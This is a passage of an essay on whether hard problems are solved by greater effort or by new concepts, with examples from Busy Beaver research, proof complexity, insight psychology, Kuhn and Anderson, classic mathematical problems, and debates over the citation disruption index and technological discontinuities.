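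*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration proved the five-state value in 2024. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but the proof also had to show that every five-state machine that runs longer never halts. There are about 16.7 trillion possible rule tables. The proof starts with an empty table and adds a rule only when the running machine needs one, which leaves 181,385,789 machines to examine.

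Most of the work went into "deciders", programs that each determine whether the machines in a large family halt. Many of them show that a machine never halts by finding a set of tape configurations that includes the starting one, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never halts. The deciders left 13 machines that needed individual proofs. One of these starts repeating itself only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. A contributor known as mxdys assembled the complete proof in Coq, another proof checker.

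Earlier experts were too pessimistic. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady later solved it, but predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. Blanchard and colleagues continue what they call a tradition by predicting that nobody will ever prove the six-state value, S(6).

Their prediction has a better basis than the earlier ones. The number of steps in the longest known six-state run is a tower of 10s, each the exponent of the one below. The tower's height is itself such a tower, whose height is a third tower of about eight 10s. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that the number is physically impossible to write in standard notation. The more serious obstacle is that some machines seem to run forever, but nobody can prove that they do.

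### Antihydra

The best-known of these machines is Antihydra, which contributors identified in June 2024. Its behaviour reduces to a short procedure that starts with the number 8 and a counter at zero. Each step adds 2 to the counter if the number is even or subtracts 1 if it is odd, then increases the number by half its value, rounded down. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, and after these eight numbers the counter stands at 10. Antihydra halts if the counter ever reaches −1, which requires more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

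If odd and even numbers came up like heads and tails in fair coin tosses, the counter would rise by half a point per step on average. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reports a simulation of about 275 billion steps, after which the counter stood above 137 billion. On the coin-toss assumption, the chance that it would ever fall from there to −1 is below 1 in 10 to the power of 28 billion. But the sequence is determined by its first number, and nobody has shown that its odd and even values behave like coin tosses forever.

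The question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously hard problem about halving even numbers and replacing each odd number x with 3x + 1. It is also closely related to Kurt Mahler's old question about the fractional parts of numbers repeatedly multiplied by 3/2. A proof about Antihydra would probably need new mathematics about such sequences. A longer simulation could settle the question only if the machine halts.

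Antihydra was still unsolved at the end of October 2026. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* then listed 1,303 undecided six-state machines, or 608 if equivalent ones count once. It also reports that one contributor settled 11 of 2,728 machines by running existing programs with much larger limits, and that a new method by mxdys later settled 113 of the 1,534 then remaining. The two lists differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that giving existing programs more computing power was settling few additional machines.

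*ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) describes an AI system by Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge that found compact arithmetic rules for 11 of the remaining six-state machines and proved them in Lean. Each rule covers many steps of a machine at once. It is still unknown whether the machines halt, so a much better description of a problem doesn't always lead to a solution.

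Antihydra is not undecidable in the technical sense. It is a single yes-or-no question, so either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, just as one short program answers correctly for every mutilated chessboard. Undecidability applies to the whole collection of machines. However, a particular set of axioms can be too weak to prove whether a single machine halts. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, ZF cannot prove this, so it cannot prove the value of S(748) either. Later versions need as few as 432 states, although that figure has not yet been verified. Nobody knows whether ZF can prove the value of S(6).

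### Equations in whole numbers

Some problems stated in school algebra are also undecidable. The tenth problem on David Hilbert's list of 1900 was to find a method that determines whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients, such as x³ + y³ + z³ = 42, has a solution in integers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed a proof that no such method exists. Together they showed how to turn any Turing machine into an equation that has an integer solution exactly when the machine halts.

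With one unknown, the problem is easy because any nonzero integer solution must divide the last nonzero coefficient, which leaves a finite list of candidates. Eleven unknowns are known to be enough to rule out a general algorithm. Difficulty also depends on degree, the highest total power in any term. Algorithms exist for degrees 1 and 2 with any number of unknowns, none can exist for degree 4, and the classical results leave degree 3 open.

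The result for degree 4 comes from lowering the degree of equations by adding unknowns. Replacing a product xy with a new unknown u, adding the equation u = xy, and repeating this as necessary turns any polynomial equation into a system of equations of degree at most 2. Moving everything in each equation to one side, squaring, and setting the sum of the squares to zero gives a single equation of degree at most 4, which has a solution exactly when the original does. As with four-literal clauses, adding variables can turn a more complicated problem into a simpler-looking one.

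A computer can try ever larger integers and will eventually find a solution if there is one, but there is no general rule for when to give up. In 2019, Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found a solution to x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 in which each number has 17 digits. No computable formula can bound the size of the smallest solution for every equation, because searching up to that bound would solve Hilbert's problem. A separate proof may still settle any particular equation.

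The problem's undecidability depends on requiring the answers to be integers. Alfred Tarski showed that if the unknowns can be any real numbers, an algorithm can decide whether any polynomial equation has a solution, regardless of its degree or number of unknowns.

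## How much work can a new idea save?

A single new definition can shorten a proof from exponential length to polynomial length. Logicians have proved this for simple counting puzzles, and have proved that lemmas and new axioms can shorten proofs even more. These theorems compare the lengths of finished proofs, so they don't measure how much work it takes to find the idea.

### Resolution and the pigeonhole principle

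Resolution combines two clauses when one contains a variable and the other contains its negation. From "A or x" and "B or not x" it derives "A or B", since x is either true or false. To prove that a formula has no solution, a solver derives clauses until it has both "x" and "not x" for some variable x.

The best-known hard case for resolution is the pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons can't fit into n holes with at most one pigeon in each. For each pigeon and hole, the SAT version has a variable that is true if that pigeon is in that hole. Each pigeon has a clause requiring it to be in some hole, and further clauses forbid any two pigeons from sharing a hole. With 10 holes there are 110 variables and 561 clauses.

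Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that no polynomial bounds the length of resolution proofs of this principle. The obvious proof is about 2ⁿ long, and *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds* describes Haken's result as showing that the obvious proof is almost the shortest possible.

Nordström and de Rezende (2023), in *Lecture 20*, present a later and simpler proof by Pavel Pudlák, framed as a cross-examination. A defendant claims to have fitted the pigeons into the holes. A forgetful prosecutor asks questions such as "is pigeon 3 in hole 5?", writes down the answers, and can erase notes. The prosecutor follows an instruction book with one entry for every set of notes the prosecutor might hold, each giving the next step. The prosecutor wins when the notes show two pigeons in one hole or a pigeon with no hole. Any resolution proof, read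 backwards, gives a winning book with at most about two entries per clause, so if every winning book is long, every resolution proof is too.

The defendant's best plan is to secretly assign a quarter of the pigeons to random holes and answer accordingly. For any other pigeon, the defendant says "no" until the notes rule out half the holes, then picks a hole for it. To win against this plan, the prosecutor must at some point hold detailed notes on n/4 pigeons at once. Each such set of notes fits only an exponentially small share of the possible secret assignments, so the book needs exponentially many entries to cover them all.

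### One new definition

Stephen Cook had already found short proofs in 1976 by allowing one more move, which is to introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for a combination of old ones. Resolution with this move is called extended resolution. Cook's proof removes the last pigeon and the last hole, and moves whichever pigeon was in the last hole into the place the last pigeon left. Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022), in *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, give his definition, which in words is:

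pigeon p is now in hole h = p was in h, or (the last pigeon was in h and p was in the last hole)

If no two pigeons shared a hole before the move, none do afterwards. The puzzle with n holes therefore reduces to the same puzzle with n − 1 holes. Repeating this leaves two pigeons and one hole, which resolution refutes in two steps. Cook's proof has on the order of n⁴ clauses, which Grosof and colleagues reduced to about 2.5n³. For 100 holes that is roughly 2.5 million clauses, only five times as many as in the puzzle.

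The new variables add no information, since anyone could replace each one with its definition. But each variable depends on three from the previous round, so replacing them through n rounds produces a formula with about 3ⁿ symbols. Resolution doesn't allow such formulas, because each line must be a plain clause. The systems in logic textbooks, called Frege systems, allow any formula as a line, but the only pigeonhole proofs known in them at the time had this exponential size. Cook and Robert Reckhow used the principle as an example where definitions seemed to save an exponential amount of work.

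Buss (1987), in *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle*, then found polynomial-size Frege proofs "contrary to expectations". His formulas count, in binary, how many holes the first pigeon occupies, then the first two pigeons, and so on. If no two pigeons share a hole, the count reaches n + 1, more than the n holes available. Buss estimated the size of these proofs at about n²⁰. Ignoring constant factors, they are smaller than the exponential version only above about 60 holes. He left open whether definitions can ever shorten Frege proofs exponentially, though he called it the natural conjecture that they can.

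So a definition that saves an exponential amount in one system may save far less in another. Linear equations made random XOR-SAT easy, but *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle* (Braun, 2026) shows that a version of resolution that uses such equations still needs exponentially long proofs for the pigeonhole puzzle when the holes are numbered in binary. Braun wrote the preprint with substantial help from Claude and GPT models. Its explicit bound applies only from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) holes upwards, where a proof needs more than 10⁵⁵ lines. *Lower bounds for set-blocked clauses proofs* (Yolcu, 2024) studies rules that formalise "without loss of generality" arguments, like the swap rule for dominoes. One system with such rules but no new variables also needs exponentially long proofs for a binary version of the puzzle, while extended resolution does not.

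### Colours without counting

Dantchev and Riis proved in *"Planar" Tautologies, Hard for Resolution* that resolution proofs for mutilated chessboards grow exponentially as the board gets larger. This confirmed McCarthy's conjecture for resolution after 35 years. Michael Alekhnovich proved a similar bound in *Mutilated chessboard problem is exponentially hard for resolution* (2004).

The useful change of representation here combines the colours with a way to count them, because the colours alone would not be enough for a resolution solver. Heule and colleagues point out that a formula can include the colours by keeping only the clauses that require at least one domino on each of the 32 squares of the more common colour and allow at most one on each of the other 30. Resolution proofs get no shorter, because dropping clauses only removes information a solver could use. But the formula becomes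 easy for cutting planes, a method that adds up inequalities, because the totals require at least 32 dominoes and allow at most 30.

### Lemmas and new axioms

A lemma is a statement that a mathematician proves once and can then use many times. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed that a procedure called cut elimination can turn any proof in first-order logic that uses lemmas into one that doesn't. The resulting proof can be far longer.

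Suppose a property holds for 0, and whenever it holds for a number, it also holds for the next. A direct proof that it holds for 1,048,576 takes that many steps. A shorter proof first uses two of these steps to show that if the property holds for any x, it also holds for x + 2. Using this lemma twice proves the same for x + 4, and using that result twice proves it for x + 8. Continuing this way, the 20th lemma covers x + 2²⁰, and applying it to 0 proves that the property holds for 1,048,576.

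The same method works on the lemmas themselves. If the property carries over from any x to x + 2^y, it also carries over from any x to x + 2^(y+1). Carrying over by 2^y is therefore itself a property that passes from each y to the next, so about n more lemmas prove it for y = 2ⁿ, which establishes the original property for 2^(2ⁿ). Each extra layer adds another exponent. In 1979, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently proved that removing lemmas can lengthen proofs by a tower of exponentials with no fixed height.

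SAT solvers' proofs still lack such lemmas. Bryant and colleagues note that these proofs can run to hundreds of millions of steps and often repeat one pattern of steps with different variables. Their format allows a proof to state the pattern once, as a lemma. A converter then turns the lemma into definitions of the kind Cook used, introducing new variables that cover every use of it at the same time.

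New axioms can save even more. Kurt Gödel showed in 1936 that some theorems have enormously shorter proofs in stronger systems. One example is the statement "this statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic of fewer than a googolplex symbols". Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If a proof that short existed, checking it would refute the statement it proves, making Peano arithmetic inconsistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement is true. Peano arithmetic can prove it by checking every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols, but no proof there is that short. Adding the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent turns the argument in this paragraph into a short proof.

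In general, no computable function limits how much a new axiom can shorten proofs. Let A be an axiom that some system T, which includes basic arithmetic, can't prove. Once we add A, "A or B" has a short proof, whatever B is. Suppose a computable function limited how much longer the shortest proof in T alone could be, for statements that T can prove. A program could then decide whether T proves "A or B" by checking every proof up to that limit. That is impossible, because T proves "A or B" exactly when T together with "not A" proves B, and no program can decide which statements such a system proves.

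Definitions in resolution can't save this much, because every unsatisfiable formula has a resolution proof of at most exponential length, as Nordström and de Rezende note. Only axioms give unlimited savings, and they also allow proofs of new theorems.

### Do people feel a solution coming?

Psychologists have looked for similar jumps in human problem solving, mostly with puzzles that seem to need one idea. In one puzzle, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake after 60 days. On which day do they cover half of it? Working forwards from the first day takes a lot of arithmetic, but working backwards from day 60 gives day 59 immediately.

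Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, asked people to mark every 15 seconds how close they felt to a solution, on a 3-cm line from "cold" to "hot". The first experiment compared five insight puzzles with five multi-step problems, such as moving discs between pegs, and 19 of 26 volunteers gave usable data. The second compared insight puzzles with school algebra, and 39 of 73 students gave usable ratings.

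In both experiments, these "warmth" ratings rose more gradually for ordinary problems than for insight puzzles, where they stayed fairly flat until the answer came. The difference was modest. The correlation between problem type and how gradually warmth rose was about 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.33 in the second, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

Before starting, the students in the second experiment had also ranked the problems by how likely they thought they were to solve them. The correlation between these rankings and their results was 0.40 for algebra but 0.08 for insight puzzles, which was not distinguishable from zero. They expected to solve 59% of the insight puzzles and solved 34%. However, the difficulty of the puzzles was quite consistent across people, so ranking them by how many students solved them predicted individual results well, with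 a correlation of 0.77.

Later experiments have given mixed results. Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues (2018), in *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles*, found that warmth rose more abruptly when people had an "Aha!" experience. *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (2016), which Metcalfe co-wrote, found no difference in warmth between solutions with and without insight when people worked out magic tricks. It could easily have missed a difference, because it excluded 70% of its trials from the warmth analysis and used only three or four ratings per trial. Webb, Little and Cropper (2016), in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, measured feelings of insight on many types of task and argued that the type of problem doesn't determine whether people have them.

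Flat warmth ratings are also compatible with ordinary search. Someone who tries the 1,000 settings of a three-digit lock one by one has no sign of getting closer until it opens, although the method never changes and takes about 500 tries on average. The ratings measure whether solvers can tell they are making progress, not whether they have changed how they represent the problem.

### Is finding a concept just more search?

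Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba argued in 1981 that there was no evidence for insight as a special process. They had given people the clue that supposedly unlocks a puzzle, and many still failed to solve it. Robert Sternberg and Janet Davidson replied that the clue might be necessary without being enough. Even if Sternberg and Davidson were right, someone who found a new representation of a problem would still have to search for the solution within it.

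Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon (1990) tried to explain the insight itself as search. They gave people mutilated chessboards whose squares were blank, coloured, or labelled "black" and "pink" or "bread" and "butter". The bread-and-butter group solved the puzzle about twice as fast as the blank-square group. Kaplan and Simon concluded that people search for a better representation, guided by cues and by features that stay the same across failed attempts, such as the two leftover squares always being the same colour. In *What makes an insight problem?*, Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2004) treat this study as an exception to the general failure of such theories to explain insight. They also report that people solving a version of a six-coin puzzle followed a hill-climbing rule, picking whichever move seemed to lead closer to the goal.

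Kaplan and Simon's general idea is correct in principle for proofs. The rules of extended resolution are fixed, so a program could list every possible definition and proof in order of length and would eventually reach Cook's proof. A definition that would seem like a new idea in resolution is therefore an ordinary step in the larger space of extended resolution.

But the larger search may be infeasible. With 10 holes, Cook's first round needs 90 new variables, each of the form "x or (y and z)", where x, y and z are three of the 110 original variables. There are more than 10³⁸⁰ ways to choose 90 such definitions. A program that looks for one rule to apply to every pigeon and hole has far fewer options. If the rule can refer only to that pigeon and hole and the last pigeon and last hole, there are four possible statements to combine and 12 rules to try, including Cook's. So finding the concept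 takes almost no work or is infeasible, depending on how the search is set up. Describing the process as search doesn't explain who finds a setup that works, or how much work that takes.

Programs that automatically introduce definitions face the same problem. The solver in *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) creates new variables, but its straightforward methods still took exponential time on mutilated chessboards. Its designers then thought of handling the board column by column and had the solver do so.

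Even when a short proof exists, there may be no efficient way to find it. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that, unless P equals NP, no algorithm can always find a resolution proof in time polynomial in the size of the formula and of its shortest resolution proof.

Whether the search progresses steadily also depends on what researchers can learn from failed attempts. Heule and colleagues were led to their swap rule by clauses that stood out in a solver's long proofs because they had only two literals, even though the solver was not very good at chessboard problems. This supports Kaplan and Simon's view that work in the old representation can lead towards a new one.

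The search account is weakest for new axioms. A program looking for useful definitions can test each one by checking whether it leads to a valid proof. It can't test an axiom that way, because a false axiom may also shorten proofs, and a contradictory one gives a short proof of every statement.

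## Did science advance by larger effort or by new questions?

Scientists have solved some famous problems by doing much more of the same work and others only after changing the question. Often they couldn't tell beforehand which a problem would need. By the 1840s the planet Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of where Le Verrier had predicted. Le Verrier then found a smaller discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and proposed another unseen planet to explain it. Astronomers looked for this planet, Vulcan, for decades, but it doesn't exist. Albert Einstein explained the discrepancy, which was 43 arcseconds per century (about a hundredth of a degree), in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. Astronomers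 could not have told from the size of the discrepancy that explaining it would take a new theory.

### Normal science and revolutions

The historian Thomas Kuhn built his account of science on the difference between larger effort and new questions. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", working within a shared paradigm. A paradigm is an achievement, such as Newton's mechanics, from which researchers learn which questions to ask, which methods to use and what counts as an answer. Kuhn compared this work to puzzle-solving because researchers assume that a solution exists and that their methods can reach it. If enough puzzles remain unsolved, the field may enter a crisis and adopt a new paradigm, along with new questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* summarises this pattern as periods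 of stable growth alternating with revolutions.

In the terms used for puzzles and proofs, scientists doing normal science search a fixed problem space, and a revolution changes how they represent the problem. Kuhn also held that theories from before and after a revolution are hard to compare because they use different concepts and standards.

Many philosophers think change is more gradual than this. Nicolaus Copernicus put the Sun at the centre in 1543 but kept circular orbits, Johannes Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses in 1609, and Isaac Newton explained the ellipses in 1687. Larry Laudan argued in 1984 that a field's theories, methods and aims usually change one at a time, and that a historian who compares only the start and the end will see one incomprehensible leap. A steep curve can likewise look like a sudden jump when it is tested at too few points.

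Kuhn later conceded in a postscript that a revolution might involve a community of fewer than 25 people, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn* describes his eventual move to an evolutionary account of science. If revolutions can be that small, it is hard to say where normal science ends. Revolutions may also matter less to discovery than his examples suggest. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) cites a finding by Wuestman and colleagues that most breakthroughs answered an existing question and fitted the current literature.

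### Problems with more parts

Kuhn's revolutions can happen in any field at any time, but two other scientists tied the need for new questions to the number of parts in the system under study. Weaver (1948), in *Science and Complexity*, began with billiards. Nineteenth-century mechanics can predict the path of one ball, and also of two or three, though this is surprisingly harder. With ten or fifteen balls, the same theory applies, but the calculations take too much work to be practical. With millions of balls, the problem becomes easier again because statistics can predict averages, such as how many balls hit a stretch of rail each second.

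Weaver called the first kind of problem "simplicity" and the last "disorganised complexity". The statistics work only if the balls move haphazardly. If they all start in a row and roll in parallel, they never collide and the averages are wrong. Between simplicity and disorganised complexity he put "organised complexity", where many quantities depend on one another in a structured way, as in ageing, genes or the price of wheat. He thought science had to make a third great advance within fifty years to deal with such problems, perhaps with electronic computers and teams drawn from many fields.

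The million-ball problem is easier only because the physicist no longer asks where each ball goes. Larger effort has since solved the fifteen-ball problem, as an ordinary computer can simulate a full pool table. Progress on Weaver's organised problems has been mixed. He asked what a gene is, and the discovery of DNA's structure five years later answered much of that question, but nobody can reliably predict the price of wheat.

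In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys known laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and work out how large collections of particles behave. He argued that scientists need new concepts and generalisations at each level of complexity.

His first example was a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with nitrogen at the top, and the nitrogen passes through the base and back about 30 billion times a second. The molecule's only steady state is an equal mixture of both orientations. Hydrogen phosphide, a similar molecule with twice the mass, flips at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has seen it flip at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule with about 40 atoms stays in one form, so a chemist can treat its left- or right-handedness as permanent. The flipping rate falls gradually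 across the series, but at some point it becomes more useful to describe a molecule as having a fixed form.

Anderson's strongest evidence was superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold materials. He wrote that physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed 30 years before anyone explained it. The delay shows that knowing the laws was not enough, but it doesn't rule out that more computing power could have helped. Physicists have since used computers to predict that certain hydrogen-rich compounds would superconduct under pressure, but their calculations rely on the 1957 explanation, in which electrons form pairs.

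He also conceded that the sharp changes in his theory are exact only for infinitely large systems. Real systems only come close, much as the threshold for random formulas gets sharper as the formulas grow. He also allowed that there might be no useful parallel between complexity in physics and complexity in biology or culture.

### Three problems that needed new questions

Mathematics offers cleaner tests than physics because mathematicians can prove that an old method has failed. The quadratic formula solves any equation of degree 2 using arithmetic and square roots. In 1545 Gerolamo Cardano published similar methods for degrees 3 and 4, which also need cube roots. For about the next 250 years, mathematicians looked for a formula for degree 5.

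Around 1770 Joseph-Louis Lagrange worked out why the earlier methods succeeded. Each one combines the unknown solutions into a quantity that takes only a few values when the solutions swap places, so the equation for that quantity is easier to solve than the original. At degree 5, the same approach produces an equation that is harder than the original.

| Degree of equation | Ways to order its solutions | Degree of the helper equation |
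|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 24 | 3 |
| 5 | 120 | 6 |

Paolo Ruffini gave an incomplete proof in 1799 that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of degree 5, and Niels Henrik Abel completed one in 1824. Évariste Galois then asked a different question, how to tell which equations can be solved by roots. His test looks at the rearrangements of an equation's solutions that preserve all the algebraic relations between them, which form what mathematicians now call a group. The equation can be solved by roots exactly when this group breaks down into cyclic groups. For a typical equation of degree 5, the group has 120 rearrangements and contains a non-cyclic group of 60 that doesn't break down. The equation x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 has this group of 120, so it can't be solved by roots, although x⁵ = 2 can.

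This is a jump in kind only if the solution must be written in radicals. Newton's method of successive approximation finds that x ≈ 1.1673 solves the second equation, and it takes barely more work for degree 5 than for degree 4. The new question also grew out of the old work, because Lagrange found the pattern by comparing the methods that had worked.

Newton showed that two bodies attracting each other by gravity follow simple curves such as ellipses. For three bodies, the usual way to find a formula for their motion is to look for quantities that stay constant as they move. Ernst Bruns and Henri Poincaré proved around 1890 that there are no such quantities of the usual kinds beyond the few already known. Poincaré asked instead which orbits repeat and how quickly nearby orbits separate, and that work led to chaos theory.

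Karl Sundman found a general solution to the three-body problem in 1912, as an infinite sum that works for almost every starting position. But astronomers would need to add up around 10^8,000,000 terms to use it. Step-by-step calculation works far better, but small errors grow. Jacques Laskar estimated that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position becomes 150 metres after 10 million years and 150 million kilometres after 100 million. Measuring the position ten times more accurately therefore extends the forecast by only about 10 million years. These forecasts get steeply harder the further ahead they reach, but there is no particular point at which more effort stops helping.

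Fermat's Last Theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat proved it for n = 4, Leonhard Euler (with a gap) for 3, Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet and Adrien-Marie Legendre for 5, and Gabriel Lamé for 7. Proving it for 4 and every odd prime is enough, but there are infinitely many primes. In the mid-19th century Ernst Kummer developed a new theory of factorisation and used it to prove the theorem for every odd prime exponent below 100 except 37, 59 and 67. Later mathematicians extended his methods with computers and by 1993 had checked every exponent up to 4 million.

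Checking exponents could have continued forever without proving Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof started from a different question. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey suggested that any solution to Fermat's equation would yield an elliptic curve, a type of cubic equation, with impossible properties. Ken Ribet proved that such a curve could not be "modular", meaning it could not correspond to a certain highly symmetrical function. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, then proved in 1994 that every curve in a class including Frey's must be modular, so no solution exists. Checking exponents contributed almost nothing to this proof, but Wiles worked on it for about seven years, so it took great effort as well as a new idea.

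### Two problems that needed larger effort

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1879 Alfred Kempe tried to prove it by imagining the smallest map that needs five. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. If that country has four or fewer, we can colour the rest of the map and then rearrange the colours to free one for it. Kempe thought he could do the same with five neighbours, but in 1890 Percy Heawood found a mistake in his argument.

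Later mathematicians kept Kempe's strategy but replaced single countries with clusters of countries. They needed a list of clusters such that every smallest counterexample would contain at least one, and they had to rule out each cluster by recolouring. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken finished such a list, which had more than 1,800 clusters, using over 1,000 hours of computer time. Another team later reduced the list to 633. The proof is largely Kempe's approach with many more cases, although finding a manageable list took new techniques.

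The classification of finite simple groups was an even larger effort. A simple group is one that doesn't break down into smaller groups, like the block of 60 rearrangements in the degree-5 problem. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote more than 10,000 pages to prove that all the finite ones belong to 18 infinite families or are among 26 exceptions. Daniel Gorenstein set out a plan in 1972 and announced the proof's completion in 1983, but one case had a gap that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled only in 2004, with about 1,200 pages. In 1965, while working through one type of group, Zvonimir Janko unexpectedly found the first new exception in about a century.

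These five cases can't tell us how often science needs new questions. They are famous partly because they make good stories, and everyone now knows how they ended. In 1970 a mathematician could reasonably have guessed that the four-colour problem needed a new concept. Unsolved problems are missing because nobody knows which type they are. Most of the new ideas that failed are missing too. In the 1860s, for example, Lord Kelvin proposed that atoms were knots in an invisible fluid. His theory was wrong, even though it completely changed the question about atoms.

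A fairer test would use a list of problems written before anyone had solved them. Hilbert's list of 1900 is one of the few that come close. Max Dehn solved the third problem almost at once. The tenth took 70 years and ended with a proof that the method Hilbert wanted doesn't exist. But Hilbert chose problems he thought would be fruitful, so his list is not a random sample.

### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

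Some researchers have tried to avoid hand-picked cases by using citations from millions of papers. If a paper replaces earlier work, they reason, later papers should cite it without citing the works it refers to. The disruption index, or CD index, is

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. With F = 6, B = 2 and R = 2, the score is 0.4. The maximum is 1 and the minimum is −1.

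Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that this score had fallen sharply across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. In the physical sciences, the average dropped from 0.36 in 1945 to about zero in 2010.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, blamed missing data for the decline. A paper recorded with no references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because B and R are both zero. A bug in the plotting software had hidden about 970,000 papers with that score from the original charts, although they were still in the averages. Holst and his co-authors checked 100 papers and 100 patents that a database listed with no references and a score of 1, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. Such errors were more common for older works.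 Removing everything that scored 1 eliminated almost all the decline for papers and much of it for patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that a fifth of the works they could match in the critics' main database were not research. The database included 456 "For Dummies" guides. When they excluded works without references, average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. Using the critics' statistical model on their original data, they found a drop of 0.082 for papers, which they compare to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

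*Nature* published a version of the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026. Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026), where Holst works, still maintains that almost all of the decline disappears, although the published title claims only that data errors "can partially drive" it. INSEAD, Park's business school, calls the remaining decline large. Both could be partly right, because 0.082 is less than a quarter of the original fall in the physical sciences. The comparison is rough, since the model also adjusts for other changes, but it suggests a real decline much smaller than the first reports implied.

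Longer reference lists are another problem. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025) reports that the average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. When a paper has more references, more other papers cite at least one of them, so R grows and pushes the score towards zero. In the example above, raising R from 2 to 12 halves the score to 0.2 even though citations to the paper itself haven't changed. After adjusting for this, Petersen and his co-authors found a very slight rise in disruptiveness from 2005 to 2015. Park and his co-authors answer that a version of the index without R also declines.

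*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Three of its five authors wrote the 2023 paper, and many of the studies use closely related indices, so the studies are not all independent evidence of a decline. But some don't use citations and instead compare the wording of patents or the features of cars and mobile phones.

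Even a perfectly measured decline would be weak evidence about revolutions, because the index doesn't reliably detect them. Larrègue and Gingras calculate that a paper cited by only three later papers can score 0.33. They also found that Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%) had the largest shares of "disruptive" papers in one recent dataset, compared with 27% for China, and they suggest that this reflects local citation habits. Jens Newig and colleagues concluded that high scores in the social sciences usually come from things like relabelled ideas and missing citations, according to the blog post *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026).

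### Jumps in technological records

In 2020 the research group AI Impacts published a survey of sudden progress in technology, which is easier to measure than progress in ideas. It covered almost 40 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of Atlantic crossings. For each trend, the researchers fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to past data and extended it, then calculated how many years of progress at the old rate each new record represented. They counted a jump of ten years or more as a discontinuity.

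They found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, measured at the earlier rate, and five more that each brought 10 to 100 years' worth. Another 48 departed from the trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too unclear for this to be remarkable.

These counts show that large jumps happen, but not how often, because the researchers included many trends that someone had suggested might contain a jump. The measure depends on how fast the trend was moving. Ten years of progress is a gain of about 10% if a record improves by 1% a year, but a 32-fold gain if it doubles every two years.

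A jump in a record doesn't always involve a new idea, either. The ten largest jumps include the first nuclear weapons, which release energy by a different physical process from earlier explosives. They also include the George Washington Bridge, which used a conventional suspension design and nearly doubled the record for the longest bridge span in 1931.

Superconductors are an intermediate case. Between 1911 and 1973, physicists raised the highest known superconducting temperature from 4 to 23 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a new class of copper-based materials that superconduct at about 35 degrees. Within a year other researchers had reached 93 degrees by swapping one element for another, a step that is on the AI Impacts list. The record rose slowly for decades and then jumped, as we would expect if progress is discontinuous. But the final step came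 from trying variations on a known type of material, and physicists still had no agreed theory of why these materials superconduct.

### Rising effort and the complexity brake

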